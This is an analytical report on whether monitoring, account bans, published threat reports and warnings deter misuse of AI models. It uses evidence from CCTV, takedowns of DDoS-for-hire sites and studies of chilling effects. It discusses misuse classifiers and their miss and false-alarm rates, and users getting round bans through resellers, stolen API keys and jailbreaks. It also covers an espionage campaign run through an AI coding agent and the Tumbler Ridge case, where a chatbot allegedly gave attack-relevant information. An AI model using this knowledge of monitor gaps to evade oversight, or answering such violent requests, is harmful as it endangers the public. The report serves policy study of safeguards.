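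## What do the camera findings predict for monitoring accounts and API traffic?

The camera research suggests that usage monitoring alone will deter a modest share of misuse, and that a provider may gain more by acting on what it already detects than by detecting more. AI companies have a large advantage over CCTV operators because they can check every request and refuse it immediately. But their usual sanction is closing an account, which may be easy to replace, and nobody outside the company counts the offences.

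### Five predictions

| Camera finding | Prediction for AI misuse | Support from the camera research |
|---|---|---|
| Crime fell by 12% on average, and by 8% with cameras alone | Monitoring alone has a modest average effect | Fair, but results vary widely |
| Crime fell by 37% in car parks, and by 34% where cameras came with several other measures | The effect is larger behind an access check and alongside other measures | Fair, but mostly British |
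| Crime fell by 2% in passive schemes | Logs that nobody reviews have little effect | Mixed, since San Francisco's unwatched cameras reduced theft |
| Newark's operators reported 92% fewer incidents once the city had 146 cameras | Enforcement weakens as traffic outgrows the investigators | One city |
| Property crime fell more clearly than violence | Monitoring deters planned misuse for profit more than impulsive misuse | Weak, since Medellín and the football stadiums are counterexamples |

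The camera findings suggest that most people who want to misuse a model will still try, even when they know they're monitored. This prediction would be wrong if attempts fell by half after users learned about new monitoring, with no change in refusals or bans. A provider shouldn't use 12 percent as a forecast, because that figure averages over places with no online equivalent.

A model or feature that only approved users can reach is the closest equivalent to a car park. All users enter through the same access point, the provider knows who they are, and it can add stricter refusals and closer review. The camera studies can't show which of these measures would reduce misuse, so the prediction applies only to the measures combined.

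Unreviewed logs may deter even fewer people than unwatched cameras, because a thief in San Francisco could see the camera, while a chat window may give no sign that a log exists. Some users will still assume that someone reads their conversations, and that belief could deter them for a while.

Automatic refusals and bans should keep up with growing traffic, because software doesn't get discouraged as Newark's operators did. The prediction about overstretched investigators applies to work that needs people, such as judging whether someone asking about poisons is writing a novel, or deciding whether to call the police.

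The prediction about planned misuse is the least certain. A fraudster has time to consider the risk of losing an account, while someone who asks for a threatening message in a rage may not. But the fraudster can also treat lost accounts as a business expense, and makes more attempts, so will learn the real risk sooner.

### Better detection or more response?

Suppose that classifiers detect 90 percent of attempts at misuse, and 5 percent of those detections lead to a response that the user would mind. The risk of such a response is then 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 percent, for each attempt. Raising detection to 99 percent would increase the risk only to 4.95 percent, and even perfect detection would increase it only to 5 percent. With detection still at 90 percent, doubling the response rate to 10 percent would increase the risk to 9 percent.

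In the earlier invented example of an offender's calculation, the sanction was worth 400 and the person stood to gain 80 after other costs. With that sanction, a 4.5 percent risk deters people who would gain less than 18. Better detection raises that limit to 19.8, and doubling the response raises it to 36. The person who stands to gain 80 goes ahead in all three cases.

Misusers often make many attempts, which increases their total risk of a response. Someone who makes 20 attempts at a risk of 4.5 percent each has about a 60 percent chance of at least one response. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they probably aren't, since a classifier that misses one request is likely to miss similar ones. The total risk also deters only people who think about it.

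### What false alarms do to the response

Responses are scarce partly because most alarms are false. If 100 out of a million conversations involve misuse, a classifier that detects 95 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everything else will flag 95 real cases and about 5,000 harmless conversations. Fewer than one in fifty of its flags would be correct.

If reviewers have time for 500 flags and choose them at random, they will find about nine cases of misuse. Raising detection to 99 percent adds four real cases to the flags, and the reviewers will find nine or ten. Halving the false-alarm rate to 0.25 percent reduces the total to about 2,600 flags, and the same reviewers will find about 18 cases. A better classifier can therefore strengthen deterrence considerably, mainly by reducing the time reviewers spend on false alarms. Real reviewers would do better because they can start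 with the most suspicious flags.

The best recent detectors perform roughly like the one in this example, at least on some tests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that monitors a model's internal activity as the model runs. Researchers at the AI company Reflection AI built it to catch people using the company's Beam model for cyberattacks. The classifier detected 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in test transcripts, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model also tested as a monitor.

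At the same setting, the classifier flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless test transcripts but only 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. In a million harmless sessions, those rates would produce about 54,000 and 5,600 false alarms. Reviewers' workload therefore depends heavily on what customers normally do. A provider whose customers include many security professionals, who have good reasons to discuss attacks, should expect more false alarms than one whose customers mostly build websites.

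A stricter setting reduced false alarms in the coding sessions to 0.09 percent, but in a separate test on isolated requests, it caught only 67.6 percent of harmful ones, compared with 78.7 percent at the looser setting. The 93.1 percent figure may also be too high, because a language model labeled which passages were harmful and the researchers left out those it didn't clearly classify.

Detectors also have trouble with timing. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. When harmful tasks emerged only over several requests, monitors that judged the agent's actions ranked a randomly chosen harmful transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95 percent of the time.

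Yet all the monitors did poorly when Pramod and colleagues gave credit only if the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had finished the task. A late flag can still lead to a ban, so poor timing weakens interruption more than deterrence. The researchers also allowed monitors to flag up to a tenth of harmless transcripts when measuring how much misuse they caught. At that maximum rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

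Responding is much easier when false alarms are rare. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against known illegal images. Such a match leaves a reviewer little to decide. No comparable list exists for requests for help with fraud or malware, so someone has to judge what the user meant.

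### Checking and refusing every request

Checking every request can reduce a model's output very little. The Reflection AI classifier reduced Beam's output by 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users, though it needed another processor in addition to the four that ran the model.

A provider can also refuse requests, which reduces the expected gain from misuse instead of raising the risk to the user. In the earlier example, the gain was 100, and it had to be at least 20 to make an attempt worthwhile even with no sanction. If the model refuses nine times out of ten, the expected gain from one attempt falls to 10, so the attempt isn't worth making. The hard plastic boxes reduced theft in American shops in a similar way, by making the goods harder to take.

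Refusals prevent less misuse when it is easy to try again. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, covering 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. Before they added the classifier, at least one of the attacks they counted had succeeded for 77 of these behaviours. Afterwards, 16 still had at least one successful attack that the classifier missed. The attacker was an automated system that got no feedback from the classifier, so a persistent person who could see which attempts failed might do better.

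Companies also don't always check everything they can. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people had access to. This was a serious gap in detection and interruption, but it may not have affected deterrence, because contractors who didn't know about it had no reason to think they were less likely to be caught.

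Logs, like camera recordings, are often kept for only a limited time. The recorders in Washington's car parks kept only two days of pictures. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the default retention period for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs as 30 days. Google's cloud service keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who first hears of a suspect four months after the misuse may find that the ordinary logs have been deleted.

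### What does a ban cost the user?

The sanction of 400 in the worked example is far too high for many bans. If having to replace an account is a loss of only 5 to the user, even a certain ban won't deter someone who expects to gain 80. The user may not lose any reputation either, since OpenAI says most enforcement happens "directly between OpenAI and the user". OpenAI also tries to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. If this works, a ban is a heavier sanction.

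Identity checks could add to the deterrent, because a passport is harder to replace than an email address. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that some users have to show a physical government photo ID, and perhaps take a live selfie, before they can use certain capabilities. The company may also ask for these during routine platform integrity checks.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a more demanding scheme for security researchers, gives them capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check for individuals and a requirement to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing members until 1 October. Anyone who doesn't comply returns to standard access.

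Organisations apply separately and describe their professional use of the models. OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* says that the company doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse, but that they reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. This is close to the car-park prediction.

A low rate of misuse among members might not show deterrence, because people who plan an attack may never apply and most applicants presumably have legitimate work to do. Still, verified users have more to lose. If a ban would make a researcher lose work worth 400, a 20 percent risk of being banned would be enough to offset a gain of 80 from misuse. To measure deterrence, a company could tell randomly chosen members that it would review their activity more closely, and then see whether they misused the model less than other members did.

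Some people reach a model through a reseller, which passes their requests on under its own account. If one of them misuses the model, the provider can ban the reseller, which also punishes the reseller's honest customers, or leave it alone, in which case the misuser may lose nothing. A large reseller would lose a lot if the provider suspended it, so it has much more reason to police its users than a small one that can open another account.

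OpenAI has warned that it may restrict its more permissive cyber models on third-party platforms, where it can see less about the user and the purpose of a request, according to the website Botcrawl. Users, in turn, may not know which model they are getting. *KBF* (2026) tested whether resellers supplied the model they advertised, using factual questions near the limits of each model's knowledge. Of 28 unofficial services, seven gave answers that were statistically inconsistent with the advertised model. Users who don't know which company's model is answering can hardly judge that company's record of catching people.

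Automated agents also separate the misuser from the monitoring. In an espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025, state-sponsored attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, for most of the work and stepped in only at a few key moments. A refusal can still stop an agent, but a threat of punishment works only if it reaches the person using the agent, who may not be reading the output.

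### Counting misuse without victim reports

If an AI provider detects 900 cases of misuse one year and 450 the next, misuse may have halved, or it may have stayed the same while the provider's classifiers caught half as much of it. The provider can't check its figures by interviewing victims, as researchers did in Cambridge, because a fraud victim rarely knows whether an AI model wrote the message, let alone which company ran the model.

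Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) shows that this makes even detailed data hard to interpret. The company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the banned accounts, chosen because investigators had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The company's scoring system rated 33 percent of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 percent in the second.

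Anthropic attributes the rise to AI making attackers more dangerous by doing technical work that they couldn't do themselves. This is plausible, since attackers shifted from using AI to get into computer systems towards using it once they were inside. But a fall in misuse could have produced the same change in percentages. If the number of higher-risk accounts stayed the same and the number of low-risk accounts fell by about 61 percent, the higher-risk share would also rise from 33 to 56 percent. Monitoring might have that effect if it deterred amateurs but not determined attackers. Changes in which cases investigators documented well could also explain part of the rise.

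The study also makes it harder to decide where investigators should spend their time. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a long list of techniques is no longer a good sign of expertise. Risk was unrelated to whether people used the chat window, the API or Claude Code, so a provider that monitored only its API traffic would have no reason to expect the most dangerous users to be there.

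Anthropic's totals for all bans are even less informative. The table combines its latest figures with those it published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
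| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, but this is poor evidence that misuse increased. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists breaking the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. The rise could reflect more users, more automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement of any of these rules. Bans averaged about 63,000 a day, so software must have made most of the decisions.

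The share of appeals that succeeded also roughly tripled. Faster enforcement may have led to more mistakes, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. Users filed only about 3.5 appeals for every hundred bans, so the figures can't show how many of the unappealed bans were wrong. Mistaken bans matter for deterrence as well as fairness, because people have less reason to obey the rules if they might be banned anyway.

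A provider could better estimate how much misuse occurs by measuring its own detection rate. Testers could submit known examples of misuse through ordinary accounts, without telling the reviewers. If the provider caught 90 percent of the tests and 450 real cases, the true number of cases would be about 500. If it caught 45 percent of the tests and the same 450 cases, the true number would be about 1,000. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how well the testers imitated real misusers, but it would be much more useful than the number of bans.

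### Detection without referral at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 without telling the police, which shows how much can depend on the response to detected misuse. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company's leaders decided against it because they judged that the account didn't meet the rule at the time, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

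The German broadcaster DW reports that on 10 February 2026 the account's holder killed two family members at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before dying by suicide. The Government of British Columbia (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27.

It is less clear what the user and ChatGPT had written. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers a *Mother Jones* article alleging that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, the decision about the police was not the only failure, because the model also failed to refuse.

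OpenAI has since loosened its rule for referrals. O'Leary told the Canadian government that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI had begun refining these criteria several months before the letter, but O'Leary did not say whether the company had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Reviewing old cases might have been worthwhile, since OpenAI says it would now refer this one.

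The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, regular reviews of its automated thresholds and better detection of banned users who return, which matters because the attacker had opened a second account. According to Michigan Public (2026), a lawsuit claims that OpenAI failed to act when the attacker opened that account, but OpenAI says it didn't know about it until after the attack. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police about the first account.

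Families and survivors filed seven lawsuits against the company in April and 30 more in early September (The New York Times, 2026). *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia then filed its own in California, claiming that one call to the police could have prevented the attack.

Lee argues in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that the province should also pass a law requiring companies to report credible, specific threats. The response would then depend less on a company's policy. But a law with a threshold like OpenAI's old one might not have changed the decision. A lower threshold would catch more real threats, but it would also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

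Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large that trade-off is. The company's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but gives no total for bans or for police referrals over violence. The Tumbler Ridge account became known because of what its holder did later. Without knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI closed and what became of their holders, we can't tell how unusual this one looked in June 2025.

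A referral would probably have had to work by interrupting the plan, since the threat of arrest is unlikely to deter someone who is prepared to die. In such cases, more deterrence could make detection harder. If people with violent plans learn that their conversations may reach the police, some will stop mentioning those plans to ChatGPT without giving them up. OpenAI would then see fewer threats even if just as many people were planning attacks.

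## Do published reports of caught abuse deter other users?

Nobody has shown that published reports of caught abuse deter other users. AI companies publish detailed accounts of abuse they have stopped, but these cover only people who weren't deterred, and the companies give reasons other than deterrence for publishing them. The most similar case that has been measured is police action against websites that sell cyberattacks. Attacks often fell by 20% to 40% afterwards, then recovered within about three months. Much of that fall probably came from closing the websites rather than from frightening their customers, whereas an AI company that publishes a threat report has closed only the accounts described in it.

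### What the companies publish, and why

OpenAI began its series of reports in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). Their activities included scams, covert propaganda and attempts by governments to control their populations. The case studies usually describe who was probably behind the accounts, what they asked ChatGPT for, and how they used the answers.

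Three more reports followed in February, June and July 2026. The June report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two clusters of accounts that probably belonged to Chinese propagandists. One cluster wrote social media comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and most of the posts got little or no response.

Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Google and Microsoft publish similar accounts, and Microsoft released its first alongside OpenAI's in February 2024.

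The companies say they want to help other people recognise abuse. Nimmo and colleagues mention raising awareness and protecting everyday users. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), says the findings should help industry and society identify and avoid threats. Anthropic's introduction refers to a responsibility to disclose misuse, and to helping other developers, governments and civil society. None of these statements mentions deterring other users.

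Sharing findings can still help deter people indirectly, by raising the actual chance of being caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. If companies regularly pass on leads like this, a scammer detected on one service is more likely to lose accounts on others.

Publication could also punish offenders in a way that a ban does not, by letting other people know what they did. But that works only if readers can tell who the offender is. Anthropic named the Chinese AI company Moonshot, which it accused of secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports the allegation that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Being named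 could damage Moonshot's reputation with customers and investors. Most of the individual offenders appear only under an alias or a code such as GTG-50014, so people who know them won't learn of the offence from the report. Propagandists who work for a government have even less to fear from exposure, because their employer already knows what they do.

Some of the people in these reports may have been forced to take part. The Cambodian network kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. Publicity might deter the compound's managers, but it can hardly deter a trafficked worker who would be punished for refusing to send the messages.

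### The missing cases

Like the number of bans, these reports can't show how many people were deterred. They are also selective. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so the number of cases in each report is a poor guide to the amount of misuse.

One of Anthropic's statements looks more informative. Anthropic reports that none of the misuse involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos-class models, except for one case of distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). People may have been afraid to misuse these models because they expected closer monitoring. But the models may have refused, since Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Would-be misusers may also have lacked access, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

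They may also have had little reason to use the strongest models if cheaper ones were good enough. Even without these reasons, a small share of traffic could explain the result. Suppose, for example, that Fable and Mythos handled 5 percent of Anthropic's traffic and attracted misuse at the same rate as the other models. There would then be about a 13 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 40) that none of the cases in a 40-case report involved either model.

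Anthropic could narrow down the explanations with figures it probably has. If refusals were responsible, its logs should contain many blocked attempts on the strongest models. If people were deterred, there should be few attempts per million requests, even from users with full access who had misused other models. Anthropic could also plant test cases to measure how much misuse it misses. Even then, a low rate of attempts could mean that the strongest models attract a different kind of customer.

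A company could test whether publicity itself deters misuse by comparing types of misuse. If scammers read OpenAI's report on the Cambodian scams and took it seriously, attempts at romance and investment fraud should have fallen after publication relative to, say, requests for malicious software. OpenAI would need to keep its detection unchanged for a few months before and after publication, which is awkward because it uses each case to improve its detection.

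### Do misusers read about it?

People on cybercrime forums follow the news about AI. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 forum threads that mentioned AI or related terms and were started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely and later added a smaller sample from the first half of 2026. Many discussions of cloned voices and faked video were about stories from the cybersecurity press, but members were mostly interested in what the technology might make possible.

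So a threat report may advertise a method to some readers while warning others. In November 2025, Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign run largely through Claude Code. The company writes that by September 2026 the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The publicity did not prevent that spread, and may not have contributed to it, because models had improved and anyone could download software that did much the same thing.

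The forum members treated bans mainly as a practical problem. They traded chatbot accounts and asked for help getting around bans, as earlier members had done with social media. Some noted that the police could watch users through a chatbot. Hughes and colleagues were studying how criminals adopt AI, not what deters them, so they don't report how common this worry was or whether it changed anyone's behavior.

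Hughes and colleagues have better evidence that refusals hinder misuse. From late 2024, members complained that ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions were hard to find and often stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the restrictions add enough cost and inconvenience to make large-scale misuse harder, though they don't stop a determined attacker. The members kept trying, so the restrictions interrupted misuse rather than deterring it.

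*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, the study covered seven months and found curiosity about AI, but also doubts about how well it works and concern about its effect on operational security (criminals' efforts to avoid exposure). Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* reports from the same study that many criminal AI services simply resold access to mainstream models, and that forum members worried these services might be logging or secretly collecting what they typed.

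That is a fear of the reseller more than of OpenAI or Anthropic. It could still deter people, since someone who distrusts every seller has fewer places to buy. The security company ReliaQuest reports that many forum users seem to prefer open-weight models, partly because they can run them privately on their own machines. They accept a weaker model in return. If they choose these models because they fear monitoring, then monitoring has changed their behaviour without necessarily reducing the harm.

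Studies of open forums, like studies of prisoners, tend to miss people who have been deterred, and the most careful criminals probably talk in private groups. A survey like the Australian one of police detainees would be more useful. It would ask people who had considered misusing an AI model whether they went ahead and what they thought would happen if they did.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

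Users who are sued risk more than losing their accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services, disabling safeguards and selling the access to others. Some of the buyers made fake intimate images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company publicly named four alleged members.

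Microsoft reported that people in the group's chat channels immediately began speculating about whom the company had identified, and that some posted the names, personal details and photographs of its lawyers. It also said that several suspected members wrote to the lawyers and blamed others in the group.

The letters suggest fear, since people who felt safe would have had little reason to write. Posting the lawyers' details looks more like retaliation. But Microsoft was a party to the case, and the people it described were the ones it was already pursuing, so their reactions can't show whether anyone else stopped selling stolen access.

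Other people were still using stolen access in 2026. Anthropic's September report describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a customer's account. It also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who used one stolen key for about three weeks. When a provider cancels a stolen key, the attack stops, but the key's rightful owner bears most of the inconvenience.

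### Arrests and takedowns of attack sellers

Police action against "booters" gives a better idea of how long publicity might deter misuse. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need little skill, pay perhaps $10 to $20 a month, and often use the attacks against opponents in online games. Like many people who misuse AI, they rent a capability over the internet.

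*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, used decoy machines that recorded attacks to measure the effect of police action. It estimated the number of attacks expected each week from the season and the general upward trend, then looked for periods well below that level. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), did something similar for two later rounds of website seizures, using two sets of decoys, records from a network security company and the booters' own figures. The table starts with five events from *Booting the Booters* and ends with the two rounds of seizures.

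| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums closes its section for booters | 30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: sentencing over the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing over the Mirai attack software | 40% | 8 weeks |
| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 web addresses, announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |
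| December 2022: police seize 49 web addresses, arrest seven people | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| May 2023: police seize 13 web addresses | No clear fall | None |

The longest-lasting effect came after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section following a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. The closure punished no one, but it made booters harder to find and removed a place where customers compared them. Customers had no new reason to fear arrest, except for what the closure may have suggested about police interest.

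The two sentencings come closest to publicity alone, because sentencing someone long after an arrest doesn't itself take a website offline. But other actions against booters took place around the time of the October 2018 sentencing. Collier and colleagues also found the falls first and then matched them to events, so their results leave out events that weren't followed by a fall. They mention three other sentencings in the period they modelled, in April 2017, March 2018 and September 2018, and none was followed by a clear fall. They conclude that highly publicised court cases have no consistent effect.

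The effect of the December 2018 seizures is also uncertain. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at a large internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues note that this reduction was smaller than their own estimate, possibly because the 2019 study had only a few months of data and couldn't adjust for the time of year.

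The 2022 result has a similar problem, because attacks may also fall at Christmas without any police action. In two of the four sources, they fell significantly at Christmas 2021, when there had been no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 fall of 20 to 40 percent as an upper bound on what the police achieved.

Publicity can provoke people too. After Dutch police helped lead the Webstresser operation, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for about four weeks, while attacks overall fell. Collier and colleagues think this was revenge.

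### Fear without fewer attacks

The 2022 operation seems to have changed what people believed about booters. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest and fewer claims that booters were legal than researchers had found five years earlier. Some sellers grew wary of the business. One wrote the day after the seizures that it was "risky and unsustainable", and another put a booter's source code up for sale.

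Police seized 48 booters in that round, and 25 of them came back, half of those within 19 hours. Their new websites attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, yet the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Customers must have found other suppliers, or new customers replaced those who left. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both rounds of seizures.

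The forum discussions may also have missed many of the people who used the seized sites. Vu and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of visits to those sites came through a detectable proxy, which would hide the visitor's address, so most visitors either weren't worried about the police or didn't know how to hide. One customer's software kept requesting attacks from a seized service for months, apparently because nobody had noticed the seizure.

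British police ran fake booters, which warned people after they registered, to make customers distrust the sellers. Light Blue Touchpaper's blog post about the study, *Taking Down Booters*, argues that this could be a powerful deterrent because any new booter might belong to the police. The fake sites attracted about 7,000 visits in two months and were mostly inactive after a week. Nobody measured how much distrust they caused among people who never visited them.

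Police have since turned to contacting customers directly. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, police in an operation across 21 countries in April 2026 sent more than 75,000 warnings to people they had identified as users of DDoS-for-hire services. They also made four arrests and took down 53 web addresses. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that seized databases contained details of more than three million user accounts. A personal message is harder to miss than a news story, but there are no published figures yet on whether the warnings reduced attacks.

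Collier and colleagues doubt that the falls they measured came from people recalculating their risks, as deterrence is usually understood. They think many customers believed that using a booter was harmless and practically legal, and that hearing otherwise put some of them off. If they are right, publicity should work best on people who don't realise that their misuse of AI is serious. It would do less to deter professional fraudsters, who already know that fraud is a crime.

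### How much could a threat report achieve?

The five sentencings in Collier and colleagues' article allow a rough guess at how much regular reports might reduce misuse. Suppose an AI company publishes a report every 13 weeks, and each has the average effect of a sentencing. Two of the sentencings had a clear effect, a fall of 24 percent for 3 weeks and one of 40 percent for 8 weeks. Counting the other three as zero, the average fall over 13 weeks is (24 × 3 + 40 × 8) ÷ (5 × 13), or about 6 percent. Leaving out the October 2018 sentencing, when police were also taking other action, reduces this to about 1.4 percent.

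Even 1.4 percent may be too high, because a court can send someone to prison, while the penalty described in a threat report is usually the loss of an account. By then the person may already have what they wanted. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so banning the consultant didn't affect it. Others planning something similar could reasonably conclude that they only need to finish before Anthropic notices.

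The propagandists in OpenAI's June report had planned for enforcement in a similar way. Their work reports discussed how to keep social media accounts going for a long time, and included backup accounts in case a platform closed some of them. People who plan for lost accounts learn little from a report of more bans. They might respond differently to a report of arrests, or to one that described how a company recovered its losses from the offenders.

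### Lawful users hear it too

Publicity about monitoring also reaches people who have done nothing wrong. The best-known evidence comes from Jonathon Penney's 2016 study *Chilling Effects*, which compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views had been rising until then. They dropped immediately by about 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and then continued to fall.

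Reading an encyclopaedia article about terrorism is legal, and presumably few of the readers were terrorists. Interest in such subjects also depends heavily on the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised views just before the disclosures, and fighting in Gaza caused a large peak in views of the article on Hamas in late 2012. Penney checked the results without that article and looked at articles on other subjects for comparison. But the study had fewer than three years of monthly figures, so it is still hard to tell how much of the change, especially in the long-term trend, was due to surveillance.

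Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker avoided some of these problems by comparing Google's figures for 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the disclosures, searches for the riskier terms fell relative to the others. A general decline in searching can't explain that difference, though a change in the news could have affected the risky terms more. Google's public figures also show relative popularity rather than the number of searches, and some people may have moved to another search engine.

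Both studies concern secret surveillance by a government, which is more alarming than a company checking for fraud. The difference has shrunk since August 2025, when OpenAI said publicly that it might refer threatening conversations to the police. The Tumbler Ridge case then brought police referrals far more attention. No published study seems to have measured whether people stopped asking ChatGPT about lawful but sensitive subjects after either event.

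There is good theoretical reason to expect that some did. With a sanction worth 400, as in the earlier example, a fraudster who stands to gain 80 will accept a risk of up to 20 percent. A novelist who would gain only 5 from a detail about poisons will give up once the risk exceeds 1.25 percent. The novelist's real risk may be close to zero, but a frightening news story can easily push the perceived risk above that level.

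Lawful users also far outnumber misusers. Suppose again that 100 in a million conversations involve misuse. If publicity prevented a tenth of those and only one in a thousand of the rest, it would prevent 10 cases of misuse and about 1,000 lawful conversations. That might be worthwhile if one of the 10 would have led to a serious attack and most of the 1,000 were idle questions. It would be much less so if many of the 1,000 were conversations in which people would have sought help with violent or suicidal thoughts.

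OpenAI could use its own records to estimate how much its reports of caught abuse discourage people from raising lawful but sensitive subjects, such as drug use or violent thoughts. It could compare the number of conversations about these subjects with the number about cooking or spreadsheets in the weeks before and after each report. It would need to separate new users from existing ones, and to check whether people had stopped raising the sensitive subjects or were describing them more vaguely. Outside researchers could then survey people to find out whether they had taken the same questions to a doctor, a search engine or another AI model, or had kept them to themselves.

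## Do warning banners change what people do online?

Warnings can change what people do online, at least briefly and among people who are still deciding whether to act. In two Australian trials, a full-screen warning reduced attempts to enter a dubious pornography site by roughly a third. Intruders who had already broken into a computer mostly carried on after seeing a warning, although they stayed for less time. No published experiment seems to have tested whether warnings reduce the misuse of AI models, so any forecast for AI has to rely on evidence from these other settings.

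### Warning people who have already broken in

Researchers test how hackers respond to banners by setting up decoy computers, which look ordinary but exist only to be broken into. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2013) ran two such experiments on the network of a large American university, reported in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*. The decoys rejected a set number of password guesses before letting an intruder in. Some then displayed a banner, while others displayed nothing. According to CrimeSolutions, the banner stated that unauthorised use was "strictly prohibited" and could bring criminal penalties, and that the institution monitored the system and might give evidence to the police.

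The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502 computers. The banner did not make intruders leave at once or break in less often in either experiment, but it did shorten their visits. For the first experiment, CrimeSolutions reports a slightly lower total, with 520 intrusions on the 42 computers with a banner (about 12 each) and 451 on the 44 without (about 10 each). The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the banner kept anyone away.

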